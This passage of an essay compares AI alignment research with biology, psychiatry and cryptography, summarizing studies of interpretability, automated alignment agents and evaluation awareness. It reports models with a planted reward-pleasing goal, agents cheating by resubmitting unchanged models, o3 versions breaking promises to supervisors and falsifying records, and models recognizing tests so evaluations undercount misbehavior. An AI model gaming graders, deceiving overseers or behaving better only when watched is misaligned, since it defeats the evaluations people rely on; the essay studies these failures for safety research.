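JCVI-syn3.0 is only partly comparable to an AI system, though. Its makers copied its genes from a natural bacterium, so biologists can look for relatives of each of the 149 unexplained genes in thousands of other species. And no one suspected that these genes might contain a plan that the cell would carry out once it left the laboratory.

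### Interpretability as biology

Some researchers who study the inside of language models have started to work like biologists. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training with evolution, because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Its artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates part of the model's calculations with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers could then trace how the active features influenced one another to produce an answer.

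When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered Sacramento.

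They found something closer to a goal when the model wrote rhyming couplets. In about half the poems they examined, features for possible final words became active before the model began the line. After a line ending in "grab it", for example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active, and the model wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

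They also examined a model in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had planted a hidden goal. Marks's team had given the model texts about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The team then trained it to indulge some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model learned a more general strategy of pleasing reward models and began to indulge other biases that it had only read about. For example, it often followed a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself.

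Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. In one example, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But when a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate" mainly because of a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes came up, rather than because of the general strategy. Some definitions of a goal would cover only the strategy, but the researchers did not need to choose a definition to tell the two mechanisms apart.

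Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that finding no problems would be weak evidence that a model is safe. They also concede that "feature" is a fuzzy notion, unlike "cell", so they are mapping things they can't yet define, as Sturtevant did with fruit fly genes.

The second study borrows from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a small part enters a shared workspace, which makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether some of a model's internal representations behave like the contents of a workspace, and listed five properties of such representations. The model should be able to report them, call them up on instruction, reason with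 them and put them to many different uses, while most of its processing goes on without them. The list is an operational criterion that the researchers could apply without defining consciousness, and they took no position on whether language models have experiences.

They looked for representations that the model could report, using a new method called the Jacobian lens. Let h be the list of numbers that the model holds at some layer, and h_final the list from which it reads off the next word. The researchers measured how a small change in h alters h_final, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

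J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying h by J and applying the model's last step gives a ranking of the words that h disposes the model to say. The averaging reduces effects that depend on one context. Suppose one pattern promotes the word "soccer" with a strength of 10 in one context and has no effect in 99 others, while another promotes it with a strength of 1 in all 100. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the lens picks out the second pattern.

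When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". They then divided the model's representations of various concepts into a part the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the total variation, and a remainder. Replacing the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder. When they suppressed the readable patterns, the model still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that needed two steps of reasoning fell, reaching almost zero under the most severe suppression.

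The lens also picked up the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from reward models. As in the earlier study, the researchers knew what kind of goal to expect. Neither result shows how often such tools would reveal a goal that nobody had planted.

### Copying, altering and rerunning

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, commented on the second study before it was finished. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers in May and June, and that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Critics of a study of wild animals can rarely get new results from the same animals within weeks.

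Developers can read every weight in a model, copy the model exactly, change one part of the copy and run both versions on the same input. This is routine for AI systems, but only a few biologists can do something similar. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, researchers freeze samples of evolving bacteria every 500 generations so they can restart evolution from an earlier point. Being able to repeat experiments easily helps developers improve an operational criterion and correct mistakes, both of which biologists relied on.

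Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how far such repetition can go. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. They described each failure as a kind of behavior. Deception, for example, meant stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false, and power seeking meant taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage the model doesn't need. Testing for deception requires a way to tell what a model knows, such as asking the same question without the pressure, but none of the ten descriptions requires a definition of a goal.

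Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, submit its code to a monitor, train the model for about half an hour and receive scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by neglecting a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

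For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement didn't generalize, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results.

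In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is good evidence that researchers can reduce known failures without defining goals. We can infer little from it about failures that nobody has described, because the agents would have had no benchmark to work on. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

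*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks whose results people can't easily check. On those tasks, AI agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and so leave developers wrongly confident that a system is aligned. Working out whether a model has a goal that nobody has listed may well be one of these tasks.

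### What does a maker have to know?

Makers have duties that naturalists lack, but the usual duty is to have good evidence that a product is safe. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Regulators ask for trials that show whether a drug works and what harm it does, and they can approve it without agreement on how it works.

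AI developers can't yet reliably meet even this standard. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause either. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. A definition of goals might not have led Anthropic to write that test any sooner, since the test depends on noticing how models behave when they can't succeed honestly.

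The duty is stronger when a developer could have built something easier to check. Naturalists have to study organisms as they find them, but developers can avoid borderline designs, as Bengio hopes to do with a predictor that isn't an agent.

The makers of the minimal cell also changed its design in a way that made it easier to study. JCVI-syn3.0 grew into long filaments and irregular shapes. Researchers added a few genes to produce JCVI-syn3A, which has a more regular form and doubles in about two hours instead of three. Another team then built a computer model of the whole cell. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, annotation or experiment supported 98% of the enzyme reactions in the model's metabolic network, and the work identified 30 essential genes whose functions were still unknown.

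The workspace study suggests a similar option for language models. Suppressing the workspace harmed a model's mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace work the model would otherwise do internally. Developers could therefore limit how much a model can reason between written steps, so that a complicated plan would have to pass through text people can read.

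The text could still be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a user's suggested answer of 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 to 0.8 and presented 0.8 as the result of its calculation. Chen and colleagues propose training automated researchers so that their reasoning more faithfully shows what they are doing. Developers may have to accept a less capable system to get one they can check, and a competitor may not do the same.

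### Models replace one another

A zoologist who finds a good test for telling two species apart can usually rely on it for a career. AI researchers have to move to new models much sooner. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a current commercial model when Lindsey and colleagues published their study in March 2025. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a different method and worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated researchers in the August study ran on an even later model.

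Some results carry over. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main findings on two other Claude models, and the automated researchers found training methods that also worked on larger models than the ones they had practiced on. But Chen and colleagues note that developers have to choose new benchmarks as models become more capable and the old tasks become easy. A failure that seems too minor to test for in a weak model may be dangerous in its successor. Some failures may also appear only in work that lasts for days. Testing for them would take longer, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

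Flu viruses also change, so the World Health Organization reviews the strains in flu vaccines twice a year. For decades, laboratories compared strains by checking whether antibodies stopped a virus from clumping red blood cells. Around 2014, many H3N2 viruses no longer clumped the cells well enough for the test to work, so laboratories turned to tests of whether antibodies stop a virus from infecting cells. They replaced the criterion without first defining what a strain is. But the new viruses still had the same few proteins as the old ones, and laboratories around the world were collecting samples all year. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model's architecture, training and abilities in a single release.

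A general definition of goals would be more useful here than in most of alignment, because one that covered every possible system would still apply to the next model. A test based on one model's features may be worthless by then. Researchers would still need a way to detect goals. They would have to recalculate the Jacobian lens for each new model and then show that it still detects what the definition describes. They could check this by planting a known goal in a copy of the model, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident.

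## Does it matter that AI systems can learn the criteria used to judge them?

Flu viruses evolved until an old laboratory test no longer worked on them, but they did so without any information about the test. Developers train language models on public text, including research on how to evaluate AI systems. If researchers publish a criterion for spotting harmful goals, the next generation of models may have learned it from that text. Critics of the biological precedent can say that naturalists never faced a comparable problem.

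### Kinds that respond to their classification

*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) explains that the philosopher Ian Hacking called a kind "indifferent" if it doesn't depend on how scientists classify things, and "interactive" if it responds to their classifications. Species and genes are indifferent kinds. A lizard may gain legal protection when zoologists move it to another species, but it doesn't learn of the move and change its habits in response.

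Hacking's best-known example of an interactive kind is multiple personality. In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books), he describes how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970. The first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists had come to see drawing out more personalities as part of their job. *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) retells Hacking's account of two famous patients. After a film about Eve, who had three personalities, most new patients had three. The average jumped after a book and a film about Sybil, who had sixteen.

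Hacking called this a looping effect because the changed patients then changed what doctors believed about multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists later renamed it dissociative identity disorder. They stopped expecting patients to have a set of fully distinct personalities, and patients stopped arriving with them.

Hacking thought that only human kinds were interactive. Critics have pointed to bacteria, which evolve resistance after doctors classify them as dangerous and treat them with antibiotics. But the drug causes this change, and would do so whatever doctors called the bacteria. This is selection, which can also push AI systems toward behavior that exploits gaps in a criterion, even if none of the systems has information about the criterion. Hacking's patients responded to the description itself, which reached them through therapists, films and talk shows. The new question is whether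 AI systems can also change in response to a description itself.

### Does text about AI change AI systems?

Fellows (2023) argued that AI assistants cannot react to the labels people give them. She called them mimics, members of an indifferent kind that companies have designed to look interactive. Her claim is true of a single model with fixed weights, which stays the same when someone publishes a paper about it. But developers may train its successor on text that includes the paper. *Social Construction in the Age of AI* (Beyer, 2025) applies Hacking's theory to AI companions and virtual therapists, and rejects the view that nonhuman things take part in looping only indirectly.

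*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such text directly. The researchers trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI in the training data. The first was trained on an ordinary mixture of web text, and the second on the same mixture with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary mixture plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and kept the other 1,503 as a check.

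| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model slightly more likely to make misaligned choices, but only in scenarios the documents covered. After further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, that model made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary text, although the harm lasted in some versions that were trained on such documents only near the end of their initial training. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger and more lasting benefit. When the researchers told the further-trained models to be helpful, honest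 and harmless, the rate of misaligned choices was 9% with those documents and 34% without them.

The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's behavior can depend on how people have described AI. It is weaker evidence for the popular worry that writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous.

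A finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic is closer to the case of Hacking's patients. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated this wider misbehavior with documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad, so reclassifying cheating changed the models' other behavior. Tice and colleagues failed to prevent a similar spread of misbehavior with their documents about well-behaved AI.

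### Do models recognize tests?

A model that knows about a test may still fail to notice that it is taking one. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental stage in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI reported in a March 2026 follow-up that, at the start of the stage, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests. This rose to 20.6% by the end, though the model had not trained on any alignment tests.

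The figure stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply acquired a habit of talking about alignment tests. But broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work became more common on both kinds of test. It also increased on tasks where the total amount of reasoning barely changed.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave better in it. OpenAI found that remarks about being tested affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved. But during the experimental stage, misbehavior on many of the alignment tests stayed common or increased even as the model reasoned more about oversight. The model sometimes guessed wrong about what the test rewarded.

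A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so written remarks can miss this recognition. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about the origin of each transcript. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

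Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, since a model that can't distinguish tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. Some of the clues also had little to do with testing. Every model in one comparison judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, apparently because of its writing style. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

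### What happens when a model learns what is rewarded

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing a criterion changes what a model does. They made two copies of a version of o3 from late in the same kind of training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

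The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The experiment separates knowledge from selection unusually well, because nobody rewarded either copy for keeping or breaking promises after it had read the documents. The copies therefore differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leaders. Selection did play a part earlier, since training had evidently made the model more sensitive to what graders reward. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

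### Would a sharper definition make this worse?

Publishing an exact definition of goals might make tests based on it less informative, because an AI system could learn from the definition what it has to do to pass. A vague idea of a harmful goal gives the system little to aim at. Beetles can't learn the criteria biologists use to classify them, so this difference would count against relying on definitions for AI systems.

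The argument confuses a definition with a test. Suppose a driving examiner has ten routes and a learner has practiced only one. If the examiner picks a route at random on the day, the learner has a 10% chance of getting the familiar one. If the examiner announces in advance that the test will use that route, the learner will pass without being able to drive anywhere else. But the examiner can safely announce the definition of a good driver, someone who can handle any ordinary road, because the only way to meet it is to drive well.

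A criterion that only safe systems can satisfy works just as well when AI systems know it, because a system that sets out to satisfy it has to become safe to do so. This was the appeal of Wentworth's True Names, which are meant to remain reliable even under strong optimization pressure.

Testers need evidence to apply even a sound definition, and that evidence will mislead them if the system behaves better whenever it recognizes a test. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, testers will see misbehavior in 0.4% of their tests. Testers who knew the 80% figure could multiply by five to get the true rate in real use. If the system recognized every test, they would see no misbehavior, however exact their definition of it.

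In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues write that even with a perfect grader, a model that aims at the grader's approval might behave differently where nobody is grading. The grader's criterion could be correct in every graded case and still not determine how the model behaves in ungraded ones.

A definition would do little to settle how to interpret one of OpenAI's results. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, a late experimental version of o3 did so in 95.2% of attempts, and the released version in 0.7%. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell at the same time, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. OpenAI could already state the difference between these explanations clearly, but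 it had no way to tell which was true.

AI does differ from biology here, and the difference weakens one of the tools biologists relied on, the local operational criterion. An AI developer can't assume that such a criterion will work as well on models that have learned about it. Developers can address this by using evidence that doesn't depend on the model's ignorance of the criterion, such as records of ordinary use or measurements of the model's internal activity. A theoretical definition might help researchers decide what to measure, but it wouldn't make the measurements harder to distort.

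### Psychiatry as a closer precedent

Psychiatrists have long diagnosed people who can learn the criteria used to judge them. The criteria are published, and some patients who read them have reasons to want or avoid a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association has repeatedly revised its manual without agreement on what a mental disorder is. Patients have sometimes forced these revisions. In 1973, for example, the association removed homosexuality from the manual after protests by gay activists.

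Like biologists, psychiatrists have found ways to do without strict definitions. *Hacking on looping or interactive kinds* (2020) describes a model by Ken Kendler, Peter Zachar and Carl Craver as perhaps the most influential model of psychiatric kinds. In this model, a disorder is a cluster of features that tend to occur together because shared causes keep producing them, and no single feature has to be present in every patient. Tsou (2025) argues that some kinds in the human sciences remain stable enough to support predictions even though people respond to the labels.

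Autism is a more stable case than multiple personality. In the London Review of Books essay, Hacking calls it absurd to suppose that autism didn't exist before doctors named it in 1943. Yet feedback makes even autism hard to count. The first large survey, in the London district of Camberwell, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and American surveys in 2006 found 57. Researchers disagreed about whether autism had become more common or doctors had widened the category and got better at noticing it. AI developers will have the same difficulty if a new model does better on a published test than the last one.

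Psychiatry is a closer precedent for alignment than taxonomy, but a less encouraging one. Psychiatrists still have no laboratory test for most disorders and depend heavily on what patients tell them. The multiple-personality epidemic shows how badly a diagnosis can go wrong when patients respond to it. Therapists believed that childhood abuse caused the disorder, and patients then recovered memories of abuse, which seemed to confirm the theory. Researchers who expect a model to have a certain hidden goal could similarly mislead themselves if the model has encountered text about that goal and produces the behavior they are looking for.

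AI researchers could copy a precaution from psychologists, who publish what a test measures but keep its questions private. Keeping the questions private is hard. In 2009 a Canadian doctor put all ten Rorschach inkblots on Wikipedia, and psychologists complained that people could now prepare their answers.

AI researchers also have an advantage over psychiatrists. A psychiatrist can't compare a patient with an identical patient who never heard of the diagnosis, but Højmark and colleagues made nearly that comparison with their two copies of o3. They could because OpenAI gave them versions of the model from partway through training, which outside evaluators rarely get.

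## Is cryptography a better precedent than biology?

Cryptographers usually publish their ciphers and assume that an attacker has studied everything except the secret key. Attackers look for cases the designer overlooked, and critics of the biological precedent fear that AI systems will do the same. Cryptographers also have exact definitions of what they are trying to protect, so if alignment is more like cryptography than biology, the comparison might favor those who want to define goals first. But cryptographers worked without such definitions for a long time, and the ones they eventually wrote don't describe what an attacker wants.

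### Encryption before anyone defined it

The one-time pad is a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and may be used only once. Gilbert Vernam and Joseph Mauborgne usually get credit for inventing it in 1918, but Bellovin, in *Frank Miller's Codebook*, traces it to a telegraph code that a Sacramento banker published in 1882.

To encrypt the message 101 with the key 011, the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1, which gives 110. An eavesdropper who sees 110 can't rule out any message. Each of the eight possible three-bit messages has exactly one key that would turn it into 110, and all eight keys are equally likely. Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. He defined perfect secrecy as

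P(message | ciphertext) = P(message),

so seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the odds of any message. This is the same as zero mutual information between the two, Wentworth's example of a True Name.

Wentworth concedes in *Why Agent Foundations?* that the pad was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it, but adds that people repeatedly got encryption wrong by accident, often disastrously. For example, Soviet code clerks occasionally reused their pads, which led to Venona, an American and British codebreaking project, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2011). Suppose a clerk encrypts a second message, 100, with the same key, 011, and gets 111. A codebreaker who compares this with the first ciphertext, 110, learns that the two messages differ only in their last bit, without knowing the key. A better definition of secrecy would not have prevented the reuse, because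 the clerks were breaking an existing rule against it.

The pad is inconvenient because both sides need to share a long key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can easily decrypt it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon produced a working scheme, RSA. Shannon's definition was no help in judging it, because no public-key scheme has perfect secrecy. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can encrypt every possible message with the public key and see which result matches the intercepted one. For several years, cryptographers had no definition of security for public-key encryption.

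### The encryption game

RSA relies on a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the private key. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, argued that this isn't enough to keep messages secret. A function that is hard to reverse for random numbers might be easy to reverse for English sentences, or it might reveal part of a message while hiding the rest. They compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, which still lets close relatives recognize the person and strangers see their height and hair color. They wanted to let people play poker by telephone, where one leaked bit about a card can ruin the game. Richard Lipton had already found such a leak in a poker scheme by the inventors of RSA.

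Goldwasser and Micali's journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), gives a definition that can be presented as a game:

1. The receiver creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them.
2. The attacker picks any two messages of the same length.
3. A referee flips a fair coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it with the public key and gives the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

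Anyone can win half the time by guessing. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better, that is, if

|P(correct guess) − 1/2|

is negligible for all of them. "Feasible" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. "Negligible" means that the attacker's edge eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The attacker can choose the two messages because this makes every useful leak count. If the encrypted text revealed whether a message was an even number, for example, the attacker would pick one even message and one odd one, and win every time.

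An attacker can win this game against any public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way. In a toy version of RSA, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and a message is encrypted by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. The attacker picks the messages 2 and 5. Since the key is public, she can encrypt both herself, and gets 8 and 26. If the referee hands her 26, she knows the message was 5. She doesn't need to reverse the function, and longer keys wouldn't stop her.

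Goldwasser and Micali solved this by making encryption random. In a toy version of their scheme, the receiver publishes 33 and 2. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number x that shares no factor with 33 and sends the remainder of x² after division by 33. To send a 1, the sender uses 2x² instead. A 0 can become 1, 4, 16, 25 or 31, and a 1 can become 2, 8, 17, 29 or 32. The receiver knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and divides the number received by 3. A remainder of 1 means 0, and a remainder of 2 means 1. Anyone can factor 33, but if the number is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to tell the two groups apart without its factors. Each bit also has far too many encodings for an attacker to list.

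They proved that any feasible attacker who won the game would provide a fast way to tell the groups apart. They acknowledged that they could not prove that no such way exists. Their theorem therefore lets people trust the new scheme if they trust that an old mathematical problem is hard.

They also proved that a scheme that passes this test leaks nothing that an attacker with feasible computing power could use. If 60% of a broker's messages say "sell", an attacker who always guesses "sell" will be right 60% of the time, and looking at the encrypted text won't noticeably help. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) reports that researchers had proposed three very different definitions of security, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao. Sloan, Micali and Charles Rackoff later proved that all three are equivalent. There is no similar proof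 for definitions of goals. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that reliably avoids cheese the same score as one that reliably seeks it, while other definitions treat these as different goals.

### What definitions did for cryptographers

Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits definitions with turning cryptography into a science. He writes that before 1982, people could gain confidence in a scheme only by watching smart people fail to break it.

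His best example is encrypting a message while also proving that nobody has altered it. Cryptographers knew how to do each separately and assumed that anyone who wanted both could simply do both, but some ways of combining them don't work. Researchers didn't define the combined task until around 2000, mainly, Rogaway thinks, because nobody had noticed that it needed a definition. Soon afterward, the US National Security Agency released a scheme for it. Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day, and three other researchers also broke it right away. He thinks they succeeded because they understood the definition. They had also been working on the problem or close to it, so we can't tell how much the definition helped and how much their expertise did. Still, a definition could help, because an attacker who knows exactly what counts as a break knows what to look for.

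Rogaway accepts that first definitions can be wrong. He and Mihir Bellare once defined security for protocols that give two parties a shared key. Rackoff then found a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some uses of the key. The definition wrongly required the attacker's test of a key to be the last move in the game, and Rogaway and Bellare fixed it by dropping that rule. Rogaway also describes protocols that prove only that someone was present a moment ago, a goal that can be defined exactly but that he considers nearly pointless in most settings.

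He and Bellare also prefer definitions that measure how well a particular attacker does against a scheme, without specifying when the scheme is secure. Users decide how much success is too much. A measure of goal-directedness could likewise be exact without setting a threshold for having a goal.

Rogaway (2012) argues in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* that people invent definitions rather than discover them. If he is right, alignment researchers can write a useful definition of "goal" without first settling whether the term is more like "crab" or more like "heat". But cryptographers can build a scheme to fit a definition they have invented. AI developers can't reliably do this for goals, because training determines which goals a system learns.

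Rogaway suspects that definitions could do as much for other parts of computer science, and admits that he has no particular evidence for this.

### Stronger attackers and misleading proofs

Goldwasser and Micali's attacker only listens. Their scheme fails against an attacker who can also send the receiver altered messages and see how the receiver responds. Suppose this attacker intercepts 17 in the toy version. She multiplies it by 4 and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 2. Because 4 is a square, 2 encodes the same bit as 17. If the receiver will decrypt anything except 17 itself, she can submit 2 and learn that the bit is 1.

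In the early 1990s, cryptographers strengthened the definition of secure encryption to cover attackers who can have other messages decrypted. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a server's error messages could give an attacker enough information to decrypt RSA messages in SSL, then the main protocol for secure websites. Theorists had described this kind of attacker before anyone showed how serious the danger was in practice.

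In other cases, the attacks came first. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have long criticized what cryptographers call "provable security". In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that presenting such results as theorems and proofs often misleads readers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they found surprising uncertainty about which definitions were right. Many of their examples appear in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019).

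One case concerns Bluetooth, which lets nearby devices communicate by radio. To agree on a key, two devices exchange points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Each device then displays a six-digit number so that the owner can check that the two match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved this method secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it by intercepting the points and changing both y coordinates to zero. The displayed numbers still matched because the devices calculated them only from the x coordinates. In a quarter of cases, both devices ended up with zero as their secret key, which the attacker also knew. Lindell's proof had assumed that the numbers depended on both coordinates, so it applied to a slightly different protocol from the one phones used.

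TLS, the successor to SSL, went through several rounds of proof and attack:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Hugo Krawczyk proves a model of TLS encryption secure, leaving out the padding added to messages |
| 2003 | Researchers recover parts of messages by learning whether a server rejected the padding or something else |
| 2006 | A new version of TLS makes the two kinds of rejection take nearly the same time |
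| 2011 | Researchers prove the new version secure if rejections don't reveal their cause |
| 2013 | One of the researchers behind the 2011 proof and a colleague use the small remaining time difference in an attack |
| 2018 | The next major version abandons this way of encrypting |

A definition can also become too weak when people find new uses for a scheme. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, requires that an attacker can't forge someone's signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes imagine a lottery in which players sign their numbers. After the draw, Bob creates a key that makes Alice's signature on the winning number look like his own, and claims her prize. Some signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this attack, because Bob hasn't forged a signature on a new message. In 2015, researchers found a similar flaw in a draft protocol for Let's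 Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for any site, but the designers fixed the flaw before anyone used the protocol.

These examples are a good reason not to treat a proof about a model as a guarantee about a device. They don't show that cryptographers would have done better without definitions. Koblitz and Menezes don't claim this, and they say that proofs rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the proofs' assumptions. The definition of a secure signature was at fault in the lottery example, while in the Bluetooth and TLS examples the problem was mainly that the products differed from their mathematical descriptions.

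### Ciphers that rest on failed attacks

Cryptographers also rely heavily on ciphers that nobody has proved secure. AES, a cipher found in web browsers and bank machines, turns a block of data into another block that should look random to anyone without the key. This property has an exact definition, but Rogaway says only that AES seems to meet it. People trust AES because many skilled attackers have failed to break it. Financial Cryptography's *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004) quotes a textbook that says the field's fundamental tenet is that if many smart people have failed to solve a problem, it probably won't be solved soon.

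Failed attacks are evidence that a cipher meets its definition of security, and the definition makes that evidence more convincing. Under the definition, an attacker succeeds merely by telling the output of AES from random data, so it is impressive that attackers have failed. Without a definition, people could disagree about whether an attack had succeeded. Alignment researchers could likewise state exactly what a system must not do and invite people to make it do that. Christiano expects the case for safety to rest partly on years of such attempts.

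AES has hardly changed since the US government adopted it in 2001, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that the same cipher is secure. But developers replace AI models within months, and even years of failed attacks on one model provide little evidence about the next. The next model may also be able to recognize the attacks as tests.

### Defining harm instead of goals

A definition in cryptography, as Rogaway explains, has to state what the adversary may do and when it has succeeded. Cryptographers call this success condition the adversary's goal, but it is not a theory of what the attacker wants. The definition covers every feasible procedure, whether the attacker is a spy, a bored student or a program that follows a fixed rule, so nobody has to ask whether a procedure has goals.

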